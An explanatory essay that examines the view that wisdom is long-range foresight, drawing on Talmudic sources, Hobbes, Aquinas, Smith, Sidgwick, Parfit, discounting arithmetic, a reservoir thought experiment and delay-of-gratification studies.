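# Whether long-range foresight makes an agent wise

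## What does it mean to say that wisdom is long-range foresight?

Wisdom is good judgement about how to live and act. Philosophers, religious teachers and, more recently, psychologists have disagreed about what it consists of. Their candidates include special knowledge, good character, long experience and an awareness of one's own ignorance. One of the oldest and simplest answers, which this report calls the foresight view, is that wisdom consists of correctly predicting the long-run consequences of one's acts and choosing accordingly.

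The view that wisdom is long-range foresight is attractive because so much folly is a failure to look ahead. But an agent can look ahead accurately and then arrange for other people to bear the harm, or destroy something that nobody can restore. How serious this objection is depends on exactly what the view claims, and its best-known statements are very short.

### Where the definition comes from

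The classic statement of this idea is in the Babylonian Talmud, the large compilation of rabbinic law and legend. In tractate Tamid, on page 32a, Alexander the Great asks the Elders of the Negev who deserves to be called wise. In the translation in Hadran's *Tamid 32*, they reply, "The one who sees and anticipates the consequences of his behavior." Avot Today's *Wise after the event* (2021) translates the Hebrew for "consequences" literally as "what is about to be born", which suggests that an act already carries its result and that the wise person can see it. The Jerusalem Talmud has a similar saying. In Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud, Tractate Sota, chapter eight, page 23*, Rabbi Abba Mari teaches that the wise man who stands at the beginning of a matter knows what will be at its end.

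Later in the Tamid story, Alexander announces a campaign in Africa. The elders tell him that the Mountains of Darkness block the way, but he says he must go and asks how to get across. He arrives at a town inhabited only by women and prepares to attack. The women point out that if he kills them, people will say that he kills women, and if they kill him, he will be known as the king whom women killed. He asks for bread instead, and before going home he writes on the town gate that he was a fool until he came there and learned sense. The women's argument is a small example of foresight, since both outcomes of an attack are bad and so he should not attack. But the harm in both outcomes is to Alexander's reputation, and the women's deaths enter the argument only as something people would talk about.

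Thomas Hobbes gives a more guarded version of the idea in *Of the Consequence or Trayne of Imaginations* (1651), the third chapter of *Leviathan*. He treats foresight as a use of memory. Someone who wants to know how an action will turn out recalls a similar action and what followed it, supposing that like events follow like actions. His example is a person who foresees what will become of a criminal by thinking in order of the crime, the officer, the prison, the judge and the gallows. People call such thinking foresight, or prudence (in the older sense, good judgement about action), "and sometimes Wisdome". But Hobbes warns that the conjecture is "very fallacious", because it is so hard to observe all the circumstances. Experience gives a person more signs to go by but never certainty, so even the best prophet is only "the best guesser". Hobbes also denies that prudence sets humans apart,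 since some beasts at a year old pursue their own good more prudently than a child of ten.

Hobbes also raises a problem for measuring wisdom by success. He writes that we call an expectation prudence when the event bears it out, though in its own nature it was only presumption. A lucky guess and a well-founded forecast look alike once both have come true. So, to avoid counting a gambler on a winning streak as wise, the foresight view has to use "correctly" to mean something like "reliably, and on good grounds".

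The modern popular version comes from Naval Ravikant, an investor and co-founder of AngelList, a company that helps start-ups raise money. Ravikant (2019), in *Judgment Is the Decisive Skill*, defined wisdom as "knowing the long term consequences of your actions". A Learning Day's *Wisdom* (2025) repeats the definition with "understanding" in place of "knowing". Ravikant was discussing business, and specifically why judgement matters so much to people who control large amounts of capital. He compared them to someone who has moved from a sailboat to an ocean liner. He also added a second step to the definition, in which someone who knows the consequences makes the right decision "to capitalize on that".

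In the Farnam Street interview *Naval Ravikant*, he calls people "very, very bad at predicting the future" and describes a way of investing that works around this. He wants to see ten thousand companies, pick five hundred that might become huge, and keep the option to put more money into the five that win. If that is good judgement, then good judgement partly means managing without foresight, which fits poorly with defining wisdom as long-range foresight.

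### Necessary, sufficient, or the same thing

"The wise person foresees consequences" can mean at least three things. Foresight might be necessary for wisdom, so that nobody is wise without it, though a wise person may need other qualities as well. It might be sufficient, so that anyone who foresees well is wise, whatever else is true of them. Or wisdom and foresight might be identical, which implies both of the other claims and adds that nothing belongs to wisdom except as a part or a product of foresight.

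Ravikant comes close to equating wisdom with long-range foresight. In Jorgenson's *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant*, a collection of his remarks, he describes the classical virtues as decision-making heuristics that all make a person optimise for the long term rather than the short term. Honesty would then be a rule of thumb for people who cannot work out the consequences of each lie. The elders of Tamid are harder to classify. Their answer is phrased as a definition, but they were citing a tradition in the tractate Avot, where foresight is one student's answer to a different question, about the right path for a person to follow. The teacher there preferred a good heart. Avot also contains Ben Zoma's rival definition of the wise person as someone who learns from everyone. Avot Today suggests that the two definitions fit together, because a person comes to see cause and effect more clearly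 by learning from others.

People have long doubted even the modest claim that foresight is necessary. The student who praised foresight named the person who borrows and does not repay as the bad path, rather than the person who fails to foresee. Sefaria's *Tosafot Yom Tov on Pirkei Avot.2.9* explains that he did so because someone who fails to foresee a consequence may still avoid harm by shielding himself when it arrives. Quick reactions can partly substitute for foresight. This argument is reasonable for consequences that arrive slowly or can be dodged, but weak for those that arrive all at once.

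The standard objections to the foresight view attack different readings, and it saves confusion to keep track of which.

- The objection from the limits of prediction bears on necessity. If nobody can tell what an act will lead to in a hundred years, then either nobody is wise about such acts or the wise rely on something else.
- The objection from unfair costs attacks sufficiency. It needs only one agent who foresees accurately, makes others carry the burden and is not wise.
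- The objection from irreversible harm, a loss that nobody can undo in time or at a cost that would help those harmed, also attacks sufficiency. It has a second line too: keeping a choice open is most useful to people who cannot foresee, so part of wisdom may begin where foresight stops.
- Rival accounts of wisdom, which add character or attention to other people's interests, deny sufficiency and identity. Most of them could accept that foresight is necessary.

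Identity implies the other two claims, so an objection that refutes either of them also refutes identity. A defender who falls back on the claim that foresight is necessary for wisdom may still be saying something true and important, but can no longer claim to have said what wisdom is.

### Predicting, caring and acting

The foresight view treats predicting an outcome, caring about it and acting on that concern as one ability, though in ordinary life people can do the first without the second, or the first two without the third. A smoker may predict his illness quite accurately and, at forty, not care about it, while another may care a great deal and still keep smoking.

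Religious teachers have noticed both gaps. FTI Yeshiva's *Parshas Vayeishev 4* (2023), notes on a lesson in Jewish ethics, says that a young person may predict the results of an act without feeling pressure to count them in the decision, whereas an older person has seen consequences follow so many times that he does feel it. *The Buddha Defines Wisdom*, a Buddhist talk, places wisdom in the next step, getting the mind to will what serves long-term welfare. When Alexander asked the elders who was mighty, they named the person who masters his desire, which makes self-mastery a part of might rather than wisdom. On their view, someone who foresaw his own ruin and walked into it anyway would be weak but still wise. That seems strange, and it is a reason to include "choosing accordingly" in the foresight view.

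Predictions don't recommend an action until someone ranks the outcomes. One commentary on the Avot passage, in Sefaria's *Avos 2:9*, ranks them by having the person who foresees weigh the loss involved in a commandment against its reward, and the reward of a transgression against its loss. Tosafot Yom Tov insists that this weighing is not the primary meaning of foreseeing, only something that people who foresee will eventually do. For Hobbes, the ranking comes from desire. He explains the old precept *respice finem* ("look to the end") as advice to keep in view what you want, so that it directs your thoughts to the means. The end is whatever the person wants, so this kind of foresight is equally useful for harmful and good purposes.

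### Horizon, expected value and discounting

Decision theorists have a compact way to write down what a farsighted agent does. Let *t* count the years from now, and let *T* be the horizon, how far into the future the agent counts the consequences of an act. For each year the agent works out the expected value of the benefits, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. It then multiplies the result by a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each year of waiting:

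V = Σ δᵗ × E[Bₜ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … T

Here E[Bₜ] is the expected benefit in year *t*, counting costs as negative benefits, and the agent picks the act with the highest V. Suppose someone can either take 100 now or plant an orchard that has an even chance of yielding 300 or nothing in year twenty. The orchard's expected benefit is 150.

Suppose an agent can either take 100 now or plant an orchard that yields 150 after 20 periods. If its discount factor δ is 0.99, the orchard's present value is 0.99²⁰ × 150 ≈ 123, so the agent plants it. If δ is 0.95, the present value is 0.95²⁰ × 150 ≈ 54, so the agent takes the 100.

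The forecast is the same on both lines. The decisions differ because the two agents give different weight to a distant year, and an agent with a ten-year horizon would leave out the orchard's yield altogether. The 150 already includes the risk that the trees fail, so anyone who also lowers δ to allow for that risk counts it twice. Taking the long view may sound like the part of wisdom closest to prediction, but it also includes a choice about how much the long run matters.

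Each Bₜ is an aggregate, a single total of gains and losses across different people, so it doesn't show who gained, who lost, or whether the agent left anyone out. The formula also adds up the years, so a large enough gain in year forty cancels a loss in year one, even if the gain does nothing to repair that loss.

That gives three tests for any agent said to be wise because of its foresight: how far ahead it counts consequences, whose consequences it counts, and whether anyone can undo the losses. The first test concerns T and δ. The second concerns the affected parties, meaning everyone whose life or interests the act changes, whether or not they chose it or can object. Some readers have found this second test in the old definition itself. According to a summary from Talmudic University, Rav Zweig teaches that "seeing what will be born" means sensitivity to how others take our words and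 actions, not intellectual foresight. The elders' advice to Alexander illustrates the third test. He insisted on marching through the dark mountains, so they told him to tie a rope on the near side to help him find his way back.

### The reservoir

Suppose a town council must decide whether to dam the narrow valley above the town. The reservoir could supply the town with water for a century, but it would permanently flood a village upstream. The council's forecasters estimate rainfall, demand, silt and how long the concrete will last, and all their estimates are right.

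The council does well on the first test. It looks a hundred years ahead, whereas a council that thought only of the next election might patch the old pipes and leave the shortage to its successors. If accurate long-range foresight were sufficient for wisdom, we could call the council wise without asking anything more about it.

Yet the forecast already includes the flooding of the village. The council can predict to the metre where the water will stop and still not have settled whether the villagers' losses go into the total, whether the town owes them anything if the total favours the dam anyway, or whether they have any say in a decision made by people they did not elect. Money can replace some of what they lose, such as a roof or a season's crop. But the village and its graves will be under water for good, and people who were neighbours will live in six different places. A better forecast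 would only describe that loss more exactly.

A defender of the foresight view could reply that perhaps the council did not foresee enough, and that it would have chosen differently had it grasped the villagers' grief and the hostility between town and valley two generations later. Sometimes poor foresight is the problem, and more foresight would fix it. But suppose two councils in identical towns have the same complete forecast, which includes the grief and the hostility. The first builds the dam, and the second pays for a more expensive scheme that leaves the village standing. If one council is wiser than the other, the difference cannot lie in what they predicted.

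## Why think that a farsighted agent is a wise one?

The two councils had the same forecast and made different decisions, so a defender of the foresight view has to mean more by foresight than having a correct forecast. Older writers on prudence used the word for the skill of fitting present acts to a distant end, and they gave reasons for ranking it above most other skills of judgement. Later philosophers added an argument that a rational person must care about distant consequences, whatever his temperament. Together, these arguments make a much better case than the one-line definitions do.

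### Foresight as a part of prudence

The Roman statesman Cicero defined prudence as the knowledge of what is good, what is bad and what is neither in *On Invention*, a handbook of rhetoric from his youth. He divided prudence into memory, intelligence and foresight. The mind uses memory to recall what has happened, intelligence to grasp what is happening, and foresight to see that something will happen before it does. *The Nature and Origin of Partes Prudentiae in Cic. Inv. 2.160* (Scatolin, 2021) prints the passage in Latin and English.

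Cicero explained why the future matters so much in a later work, *On Duties*. He wrote that an animal responds to what its senses put in front of it, whereas a human being perceives consequences, compares similar cases, connects the future with the present and prepares for the whole course of a life. (Hobbes later denied this contrast.) Cicero also observed that people trust those "whom we believe can foresee the future", but he added in the same sentence that such people must also be able to settle the matter when the crisis comes. His definition of prudence in *On Invention* starts from knowledge of good and bad, so his prudent person already knows what would make a predicted outcome bad. He lists justice as a separate virtue.

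In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas expanded Cicero's three parts of prudence to eight in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition). In New Advent's translation, *Question 48. The parts of prudence*, he calls them parts in the sense that walls, roof and foundations are parts of a house. Five concern knowing: memory, understanding, reasoning, shrewdness and docility (a readiness to learn from others). The other three, foresight, circumspection and caution, concern applying that knowledge.

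Aquinas argued that foresight comes first among the parts of prudence. Nobody can change the past, or the present while it lasts, so the only things a person can direct towards an end are future events that could go either way. Prudence is therefore properly concerned only with those events, and memory, reasoning and the rest are useful because they help someone direct them well. This is a good argument that foresight is necessary, since a person who had no idea what would follow from any act would have no basis for deliberating.

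Aquinas also considered and rejected the claim that foresight is the same thing as prudence. According to the objection he considered, an old etymology derives "prudent" from the Latin for "seeing from afar", so foresight seems to be prudence itself and therefore cannot be a part of it. He replied that foresight is the principal part, which gives the whole its unity and its name, but that the others are still parts. He also rejected the objection that circumspection is unnecessary because anyone who can see distant things can see near ones. Knowing how things usually turn out does not tell you whether the present case is an exception. For example, showing affection is generally a good way to win someone's affection, but it fails with a person who is proud or who suspects flattery. Caution, the last of the eight parts of prudence, deals with obstacles from outside. He thought that some misfortunes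 are too rare and varied for anyone to foresee, but that a prudent person can still prepare so that they do less harm.

A modern defender might reply that circumspection and caution are only more foresight, since someone who foresaw everything would know about the flattery and the accident. According to Aquinas, Cicero did include both in foresight. But foresight in that sense covers far more than prediction, and Aquinas's own use of the word already includes right counsel, right judgement and right command, with a good end in view. Anyone who had all that would be very close to wise. This doesn't support the popular definition, though, because that definition covers only knowing consequences.

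### Seeing far and holding out

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith named two qualities as the most useful to the person who has them. The first is superior reason, by which we discern "the remote consequences of all our actions" and foresee the likely benefit or harm. The second is self-command, which lets us give up a present pleasure or endure a present pain for the sake of something greater later on. Smith defined prudence as the union of the two. His account explains how a smoker can predict his illness and keep smoking, since he has the foresight that prudence requires but lacks the self-command.

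Smith also argued that people admire this combination for more than its usefulness. In his account, a spectator who does not feel a man's appetites is as interested in a pleasure the man will enjoy in a year as in one he could enjoy now, so giving up a larger later pleasure for a smaller present one looks absurd to the spectator. A man who waits for the larger pleasure sees his life as the spectator does. Few people manage this, so people admire those who do, even when their only aim is to make a fortune.

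That last concession limits what we can conclude from Smith's account of prudence. He calls prudence the virtue most useful to the individual, and separately lists humanity, justice, generosity and public spirit as the qualities most useful to others. Later in the book he says that perfect virtue requires prudence, justice and benevolence together, and that without self-command, even perfect knowledge of their rules is not enough to make a person follow them. A farsighted miser is prudent in Smith's sense, which is close to the modern sense of rational care for one's own future, but he may lack the other virtues.

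Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wanted a procedure for the weighing itself. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he measured the value of a pleasure or pain to the person who feels it by its intensity, duration, certainty, and propinquity, or nearness in time. To judge an act, he added fecundity, the chance that a feeling will lead to more of the same kind, and purity, the chance that it will not lead to the opposite kind. The pleasure of heavy drinking, for example, is intense but low in purity, because pain is likely to follow. A seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people affected. For each of those people, Bentham would add up the pleasures and pains that the act causes first and those that follow from them, and find the balance of pleasure over pain or pain over pleasure. He would then add up the balances for everyone.

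Nobody can estimate fecundity or purity without looking past the first effect of an act, so Bentham's calculation requires foresight. He thought that judgements became more exact as they came closer to the full calculation, though he did not expect anyone to carry it out before every decision. He pointed out that buyers of land already reason this way. They pay more for an estate the longer they will hold it, the surer they are of getting it, and the sooner it becomes theirs.

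### Why a later day should count as much as today

Bentham lists nearness and certainty as separate factors in a pleasure's value, so a distant pleasure loses value once because it may never arrive and again because it is distant. In a lecture on rationality and time, Derek Parfit (1984) reported that C. I. Lewis had called the second discount "the principle of fractional prudence" and thought it too plainly irrational to be worth discussing. Parfit himself called this attitude the bias towards the near.

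Henry Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, had already corrected Bentham on the point. He accepted that uncertainty lowers the value of a distant pleasure, and held that distance alone does not: "my feelings a year hence should be just as important to me" as my feelings in the next minute, provided I could forecast both equally well. Philosophers call this principle temporal neutrality. In the terms of the formula for V, it sets the discount factor δ at 1 for a person's own well-being and leaves all the doubt to the probabilities. If the orchard's 150 and the 100 available now are amounts of well-being, the temporally neutral agent plants the orchard. (Money is different, because a sum received today can earn interest.)

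The argument from temporal neutrality to the foresight view can be set out in steps.

1. What makes a pain bad for someone is what it is like to undergo it, including how strong it is and how long it lasts.
2. Once the risk that it may not happen has been counted, being further off in the future changes neither of these.
3. A rational person gives different weight to two experiences only if they differ in something that makes one of them better or worse.
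4. So a rational person gives equal weight to equally good or bad experiences, whenever in his future they fall.
5. Most of a person's future lies well beyond the present moment, and many acts affect it. To give it its proper weight, he has to find out how they will affect it, and choose accordingly.

The argument depends most on its third step, which Parfit's best-known case supports. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He makes no mistake of fact. He knows that the Tuesday pain will hurt as much as any other, that he will be the one to feel it, and that when Tuesday comes he will mind it as anyone would.

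Most people who hear the case think the man irrational, and the obvious explanation is that the day of the week has nothing to do with how bad a pain is. A defender of neutrality then asks why "it will be a long time from now" is any better a reason than "it will be on a Tuesday". The comparison is effective but not decisive, because someone can reject indifference to Tuesdays and still think that distance in time makes some difference. Almost nobody has future-Tuesday indifference, which draws a sharp line in an arbitrary place, whereas the bias towards the near that almost everybody has varies by degrees.

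### Is it irrational to prefer the near?

Sidgwick thought that equal concern for all parts of one's life was a prominent element in the common idea of rational conduct. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, replies that he was almost certainly wrong, because most people have strong preferences that conflict with it. For example, Leora Urim Sung notes in *Time Bias and Altruism* that many people would choose a two-day skiing holiday this year over a three-day one in five years, and that many put off the dentist although they know that waiting will mean more pain. The prevalence of these preferences deprives Sidgwick of the support he claimed from common sense, although it does not make them rational.

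Near bias is easier to condemn when it makes people reverse their own plans. Hume noticed that when he thought about an action a year away, he always resolved to prefer the greater good, but that his resolution weakened as the time came closer. Psychologists describe this pattern with a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls steeply at first and more gently as the wait gets longer. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of months until it arrives. From a year away, 100 in month twelve is worth about 7.7 to him and 150 in month thirteen about 10.7, so he plans to wait for the 150. When month twelve arrives, the 100 is worth 100 and the 150 is worth 75, so he abandons his plan and takes the 100, even though he has learned nothing new.

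An agent with a constant discount factor never does this. If δ is 0.8 a month, the later reward is worth 1.2 times the earlier one however far away both are, so the agent sticks to the plan. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports general agreement that hyperbolic discounting is irrational, but much less agreement on whether near bias is irrational in itself or only when it leads to such inconsistency. The steady discounter carries out his plans, though they give less to his later years, so anyone who wants to criticize him needs an objection other than inconsistency.

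The main defence of the steady discounter compares his later selves with other people. LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* points out that we usually think we have stronger reasons to help friends and children than strangers, because of our bonds with them. If closeness can affect what we owe to others, it may also affect what we owe to ourselves at different times. A woman of thirty may share her projects, memories and friendships with herself at thirty-one, but few of them with herself at eighty, so it may be reasonable for her to favour the self she is closer to.

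This defence justifies some near bias, but less than people actually have. Partiality allows a parent to buy presents for her own child and none for the neighbour's, but not to inflict a great harm on a stranger to spare her child a small one. The blog post *Temporal Neutrality* (2007) describes Parfit's character Proximus, who would accept intense pain later to avoid mild pain now. No ordinary theory of friendship would excuse him. The timing doesn't fit either. A person's bonds with herself next week are practically as strong as her bonds with herself tomorrow, yet value falls most steeply over that period on the hyperbolic curve. Weakening bonds might justify a mild discount over decades, but they can't explain why she puts off the dentist from Monday to Friday.

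Parfit also challenged neutrality by considering attitudes to past pain. People are relieved when a pain is over, and many would rather learn that they had a long painful operation yesterday than that they face a short one tomorrow. If mere timing could never matter, that preference would be irrational as well, which is hard to believe. The foresight view doesn't have to resolve this puzzle, because it is a theory about choosing. No choice alters yesterday's pain, so the view needs neutrality only between the parts of the future.

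The argument for weighing all years equally still supports a strong presumption against giving up a large later good for a small earlier one. It doesn't prove that every year counts exactly the same, but the presumption is enough for most practical purposes. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that common sense recognises a Duty of Prudence, meaning due concern for one's own happiness, and someone who never looks ahead cannot fulfil it. But the argument concerns how much weight a person gives to later consequences, and assumes that he can find out what they are. An agent who weighs all years equally but forecasts badly will make real sacrifices today for benefits that never come.

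### From one life to all lives

Consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, extends the case from people planning their own lives to everyone. Sidgwick supported this extension with a second principle that resembles the first. Just as a moment should not count for less because it comes later, a good, viewed impartially, should not count for less because it belongs to somebody else. Smith's idea of the spectator can be extended in the same way. Smith wrote that a soldier who gives up his life for his officer sees the two lives as a bystander would, and the soldier's own life has no special importance to the bystander.

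Put both principles together and the earlier formula takes a simpler form. Let *wᵢₜ* stand for the well-being of person *i* at time *t*:

W = Σ E[wᵢₜ], summed over every affected person *i* and every time *t*

There is no discount factor, and the agent has no special place among the people counted. The best act is the one with the highest W. If wisdom is good judgement about how to act, and the best act is the one with the best total future, then a wise agent reliably finds that act and does it. To find it, the agent must work out what each option would lead to, for everyone and for as long as the effects last. This is probably the best argument for the foresight view. By its standard, Alexander reasoned badly outside the town of women because he left their deaths out of the total.

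The argument has two weaknesses. First, someone can accept Sidgwick's principles, on which neither the timing of a benefit nor the identity of the beneficiary matters in itself, and still believe that a promise or a right sometimes outweighs a larger total. Second, the argument moves from one life to many. A person who suffers now for a later benefit gets the benefit himself, but when benefits are summed across people, the loser may get nothing. If one accepts its premises, the argument does establish that foresight must cover everyone affected. A defender can then say that the council which left the villagers out of its total was never fully farsighted. This improves on the popular definition, but the improvement comes from a moral principle about whom to count, not from better prediction.

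### Do patient people do better?

Defenders of the foresight view can also point out that people who look ahead seem to lead better lives. The most famous evidence comes from a test that the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues gave to children at Stanford University's nursery school, starting in the late 1960s. An adult showed a child of about four a treat, such as a marshmallow, and left the room. The child could call the adult back and eat one treat immediately, or wait for the adult to return and get two.

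Shoda, Mischel and Peake (1990), in *Predicting Adolescent Cognitive and Self-Regulatory Competencies from Preschool Delay of Gratification*, followed some of these children into adolescence. Among those who had waited with the treats in view and no advice on how to hold out, waiting time had a correlation of 0.42 with verbal scores and 0.57 with mathematics scores on the SAT, a US university entrance test. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) These correlations are large for a few minutes' observation of a small child, but they come from 35 children, all from one university's nursery school.

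In *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018) used a much larger and more varied American sample of 918 children and focused on the 552 whose mothers had not completed college. In that group, each extra minute a child waited at age four was associated with school achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at fifteen. This association was half as strong as in the Stanford work, and it shrank by a further two thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Associations with behaviour at fifteen were even weaker and rarely statistically significant. Such controls can remove too much, because early abilities may be part of what enables a child to wait. Still, most of the difference in achievement was between children who waited at least twenty seconds, a very short horizon, and those who did not.

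The relation had almost disappeared by adulthood. Sperber, Vandell, Duncan and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of Gratification and Adult Outcomes*, examined 702 people from the same cohort at age 26. Waiting time had a correlation of 0.17 with educational attainment and −0.17 with body mass index, explaining about 3% of the variation in each. Nearly all the associations lost statistical significance after adjustment. Benjamin, Laibson, Mischel and colleagues (2020) followed up 113 of the Stanford children in their late forties. Preschool waiting had an average correlation of 0.02 with eleven outcomes such as income, net worth and debt. Adding self-regulation questionnaires from ages 17, 27 and 37 produced an index with a correlation of 0.19, which was just as high without the marshmallow test.

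Broader measures of self-control have predicted later outcomes more reliably than a single test with a sweet. Moffitt, Arseneault, Belsky and colleagues (2011), in *A Gradient of Childhood Self-Control Predicts Health, Wealth, and Public Safety*, followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. They combined ratings of each child's self-control between the ages of three and eleven from observers, parents, teachers and the children themselves. By age thirty-two, 43% of the fifth with the lowest self-control had a criminal conviction, compared with 13% of the fifth with the highest. The lowest fifth were also more likely to have several health problems (27% against 11%) and a low income (32% against 10%). These associations remained after adjusting for intelligence and the family's social class. In a separate British study of about 500 pairs of twins raised together, the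 twin with less self-control at five did worse in school and behaviour at twelve.

This is decent evidence for Smith's second quality, self-command, but very little evidence for his first. The Dunedin ratings covered traits such as impulsiveness, inattention and giving up easily. Nobody asked the children to make forecasts and checked them years later. The marshmallow test does involve a forecast, that the adult will come back with a second treat, but it measures only how long the child waits. *Rational Snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) showed how much that forecast affects the waiting. Before the test, an adult promised 28 young children better art materials, then either brought them or came back with an apology. Children who had seen the adult keep the promise waited about twelve minutes on average for the second marshmallow, while those who had seen the adult break it waited about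 three. Given what the second group knew of that adult, eating the first marshmallow may well have been the better judgement.

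## What do other accounts say wisdom requires?

The elders who answered Alexander were citing Mishnah Avot 2:9, where foresight is one of five answers that a teacher's students give about the right path. The other four, as translated in Posen Library's *The Sayings of Rabban Yoḥanan ben Zakkai and His Students*, are a good eye, a good associate, a good neighbour and a good heart. The teacher prefers the good heart because it includes all the others.

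Having a good heart plausibly includes being a good neighbour, but it less clearly includes foresight, because kind people often misjudge consequences. Tehillim Online's *Chapter 2 / Mishnah 9* gives a traditional explanation, that the heart sets all a person's other faculties in motion. That would explain why a kind person tries to foresee consequences, but not why she would foresee them correctly.

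The Maharal of Prague, a sixteenth-century rabbi, thought that the two traits had no obvious connection. He connected them by reading the five answers as steps in generosity, an interpretation that appears in D.A.F.'s *Pirkei Avot*. A person with a good eye wishes others well, a good friend advises them, and a good neighbour lends them things when he loses nothing by it. Someone who foresees consequences also lends money, because he expects to need help himself one day. He may refuse if helping would leave him worse off, since the loss is certain and the return is only possible, whereas a good-hearted person would still help.

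This is a shaky reading of the text. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Maharal on Avot* points out that nothing in the Mishnah suggests a rising order, and that the teacher once said Eliezer, who gave the supposedly lowest answer, outweighed all the other sages. But the Maharal does describe a recognisable kind of person, who predicts well and is kind only as far as kindness benefits them. A defender of the foresight view can agree that the good-hearted person is better and still insist that the calculating one is wise. Answering that defence requires an account of wisdom that includes good aims.

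### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness. Practical wisdom is the excellence of deliberating well about how to live and act, while cleverness is the ability to find the means to whatever goal one has. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, because people with good intentions achieve little if they can't work out how to carry them out. But people with bad goals can be clever too, and Aristotle called their cleverness ruthless.

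A moneylender with perfect foresight would know which farmers will miss a payment, and in which month, and what their land will be worth in thirty years, when the railway arrives. If he lends only to farmers whose land he wants, he is still wise by Ravikant's definition, but Aristotle would call him clever rather than wise, and seeing even further ahead would only make him more dangerous.

Aristotle argued that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and he held that only a good person sees that premise correctly, because wickedness deceives people about where to start. On this account, the moneylender starts from the false belief that owning the valley is best, even if his later steps are flawless. Aquinas made foresight the principal part of prudence but still required a good end.

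This argument works only if people can be mistaken about ends. If the end is whatever a person wants, as Hobbes treated it, the moneylender has made no mistake. If he has made one, foresight could not reveal it to him, because the farmers will lose their land exactly when he predicted. A good forecaster with bad aims gets what he expected, so he lacks the failed predictions that alert a bad forecaster to his errors.

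Being kind or brave by nature is not enough for practical wisdom either. Aristotle thought that this natural virtue differs from virtue in the strict sense much as cleverness differs from practical wisdom. In *Can We Measure Practical Wisdom?*, the philosopher Jason Swartwood describes a doctor who hides a terminal diagnosis to spare a patient distress. The doctor is compassionate, but the decision may well be unwise.

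Aristotle held that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all, which would make wise people extremely rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) also describes a less demanding view, on which wisdom depends on other good qualities, and on some more than others. Even this view excludes the moneylender, because he has no concern at all for the people he ruins.

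### What else a wise person has to know

Recent philosophers mostly agree that a wise person knows or understands how to live well, but they disagree about what that involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Nozick's (1989) list of fifteen things a wise person needs to know, including "when to take a long-term view". Several other items also depend on foresight, such as knowing which means will achieve a goal without sacrificing too much, and which dangers lie in the way. But a person could predict very well and still fail to understand his own motives, recognise when he has achieved enough, or know how to accept limits he can't change.

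Nozick's wording also implies that taking the long view is sometimes a mistake. A man who sits by his dying mother and works out what her house will sell for in ten years may forecast the price accurately, but he has misjudged what matters at that moment.

Nozick described wisdom as the knowledge that people need in order to live well. Dennis Whitcomb, in *Wisdom* (2011), objects that people can live well with quite different sets of beliefs, so no particular set is needed and nobody could be wise by Nozick's definition. This is a good reason not to require all fifteen items of everyone, but it doesn't make long-range foresight any more central to wisdom.

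Stephen Grimm, in a paper also called *Wisdom* (2015), argues that wisdom requires three kinds of knowledge. A wise person knows what is good or important for well-being, where she stands in relation to it, and a strategy for obtaining it. To show why people need to know where they stand, he describes a husband who rightly believes that a loving marriage matters but mistakenly thinks he has one. His selfishness has been eroding the marriage for years, but he sees no reason to change.

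A defender of the foresight view can accommodate much of this. The husband could hardly forecast the future of his marriage correctly while being so wrong about its present state, and a strategy relies on predictions about what will work. Even learning what matters partly involves learning to predict. In another of Grimm's examples, someone who dreads losing his job loses it, finds that he can cope, and realises that losing his friends or his health would have been much worse. But foresight can't determine which outcomes matter most. A man might predict exactly what it would be like to lose his job and what it would be like to lose his integrity, and still sacrifice his integrity to keep the job.

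Grimm also notices that we speak of wise gardeners and wise stock analysts, but that it sounds odd to call someone wise at logic. He suggests this is because logic allows certainty, whereas we need wisdom when it is unclear what matters or how to achieve it. If he is right, perfect foresight would remove much of the need for wisdom about means without reducing the need for wisdom about ends.

Grimm leaves open whose well-being the wise person should care about. He quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall, who praised indigenous people for asking how a major decision would affect people seven generations ahead and contrasted them with people who think about the next shareholders' meeting. She was asking for a longer horizon and for concern about more people. Someone could have the longer horizon without the wider concern if he planned seven generations ahead for his own descendants and ignored everyone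 else's.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a wise person has to be right. Grimm thinks wisdom requires knowledge, so a wise person's beliefs must be true. Sharon Ryan thinks well-justified beliefs are enough. Ptolemy had good reasons for his false beliefs about the solar system, and in her view bad luck of this kind should not stop someone from being wise. Her position fits the more careful version of the foresight view, on which good grounds matter more than a lucky result. For example, a council that consulted the best rainfall records before an unprecedented drought was not necessarily foolish.

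### Wisdom as a skill

Swartwood (2013) also models practical wisdom as an expert skill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares wise people to experts such as experienced firefighters, who use both intuition and deliberation. In his model, a wise person reliably makes good decisions about how to live, all things considered.

Swartwood reports that, in early research on chess, experts did not think further ahead than novices about the consequences of their moves. One would expect chess to favour foresight, because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. A task that asked players to choose the best move in a given position predicted their ranking much better than memory tests did. Still, early studies of one game can't settle how people make good decisions about their lives.

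People also need feedback to develop a skill. Matt Stichter, who defends a similar approach, has discussed how hard it is to tell whether one's moral decisions are right. A firefighter may learn within minutes whether a decision was good, but someone who makes a decision for his great-grandchildren will never find out.

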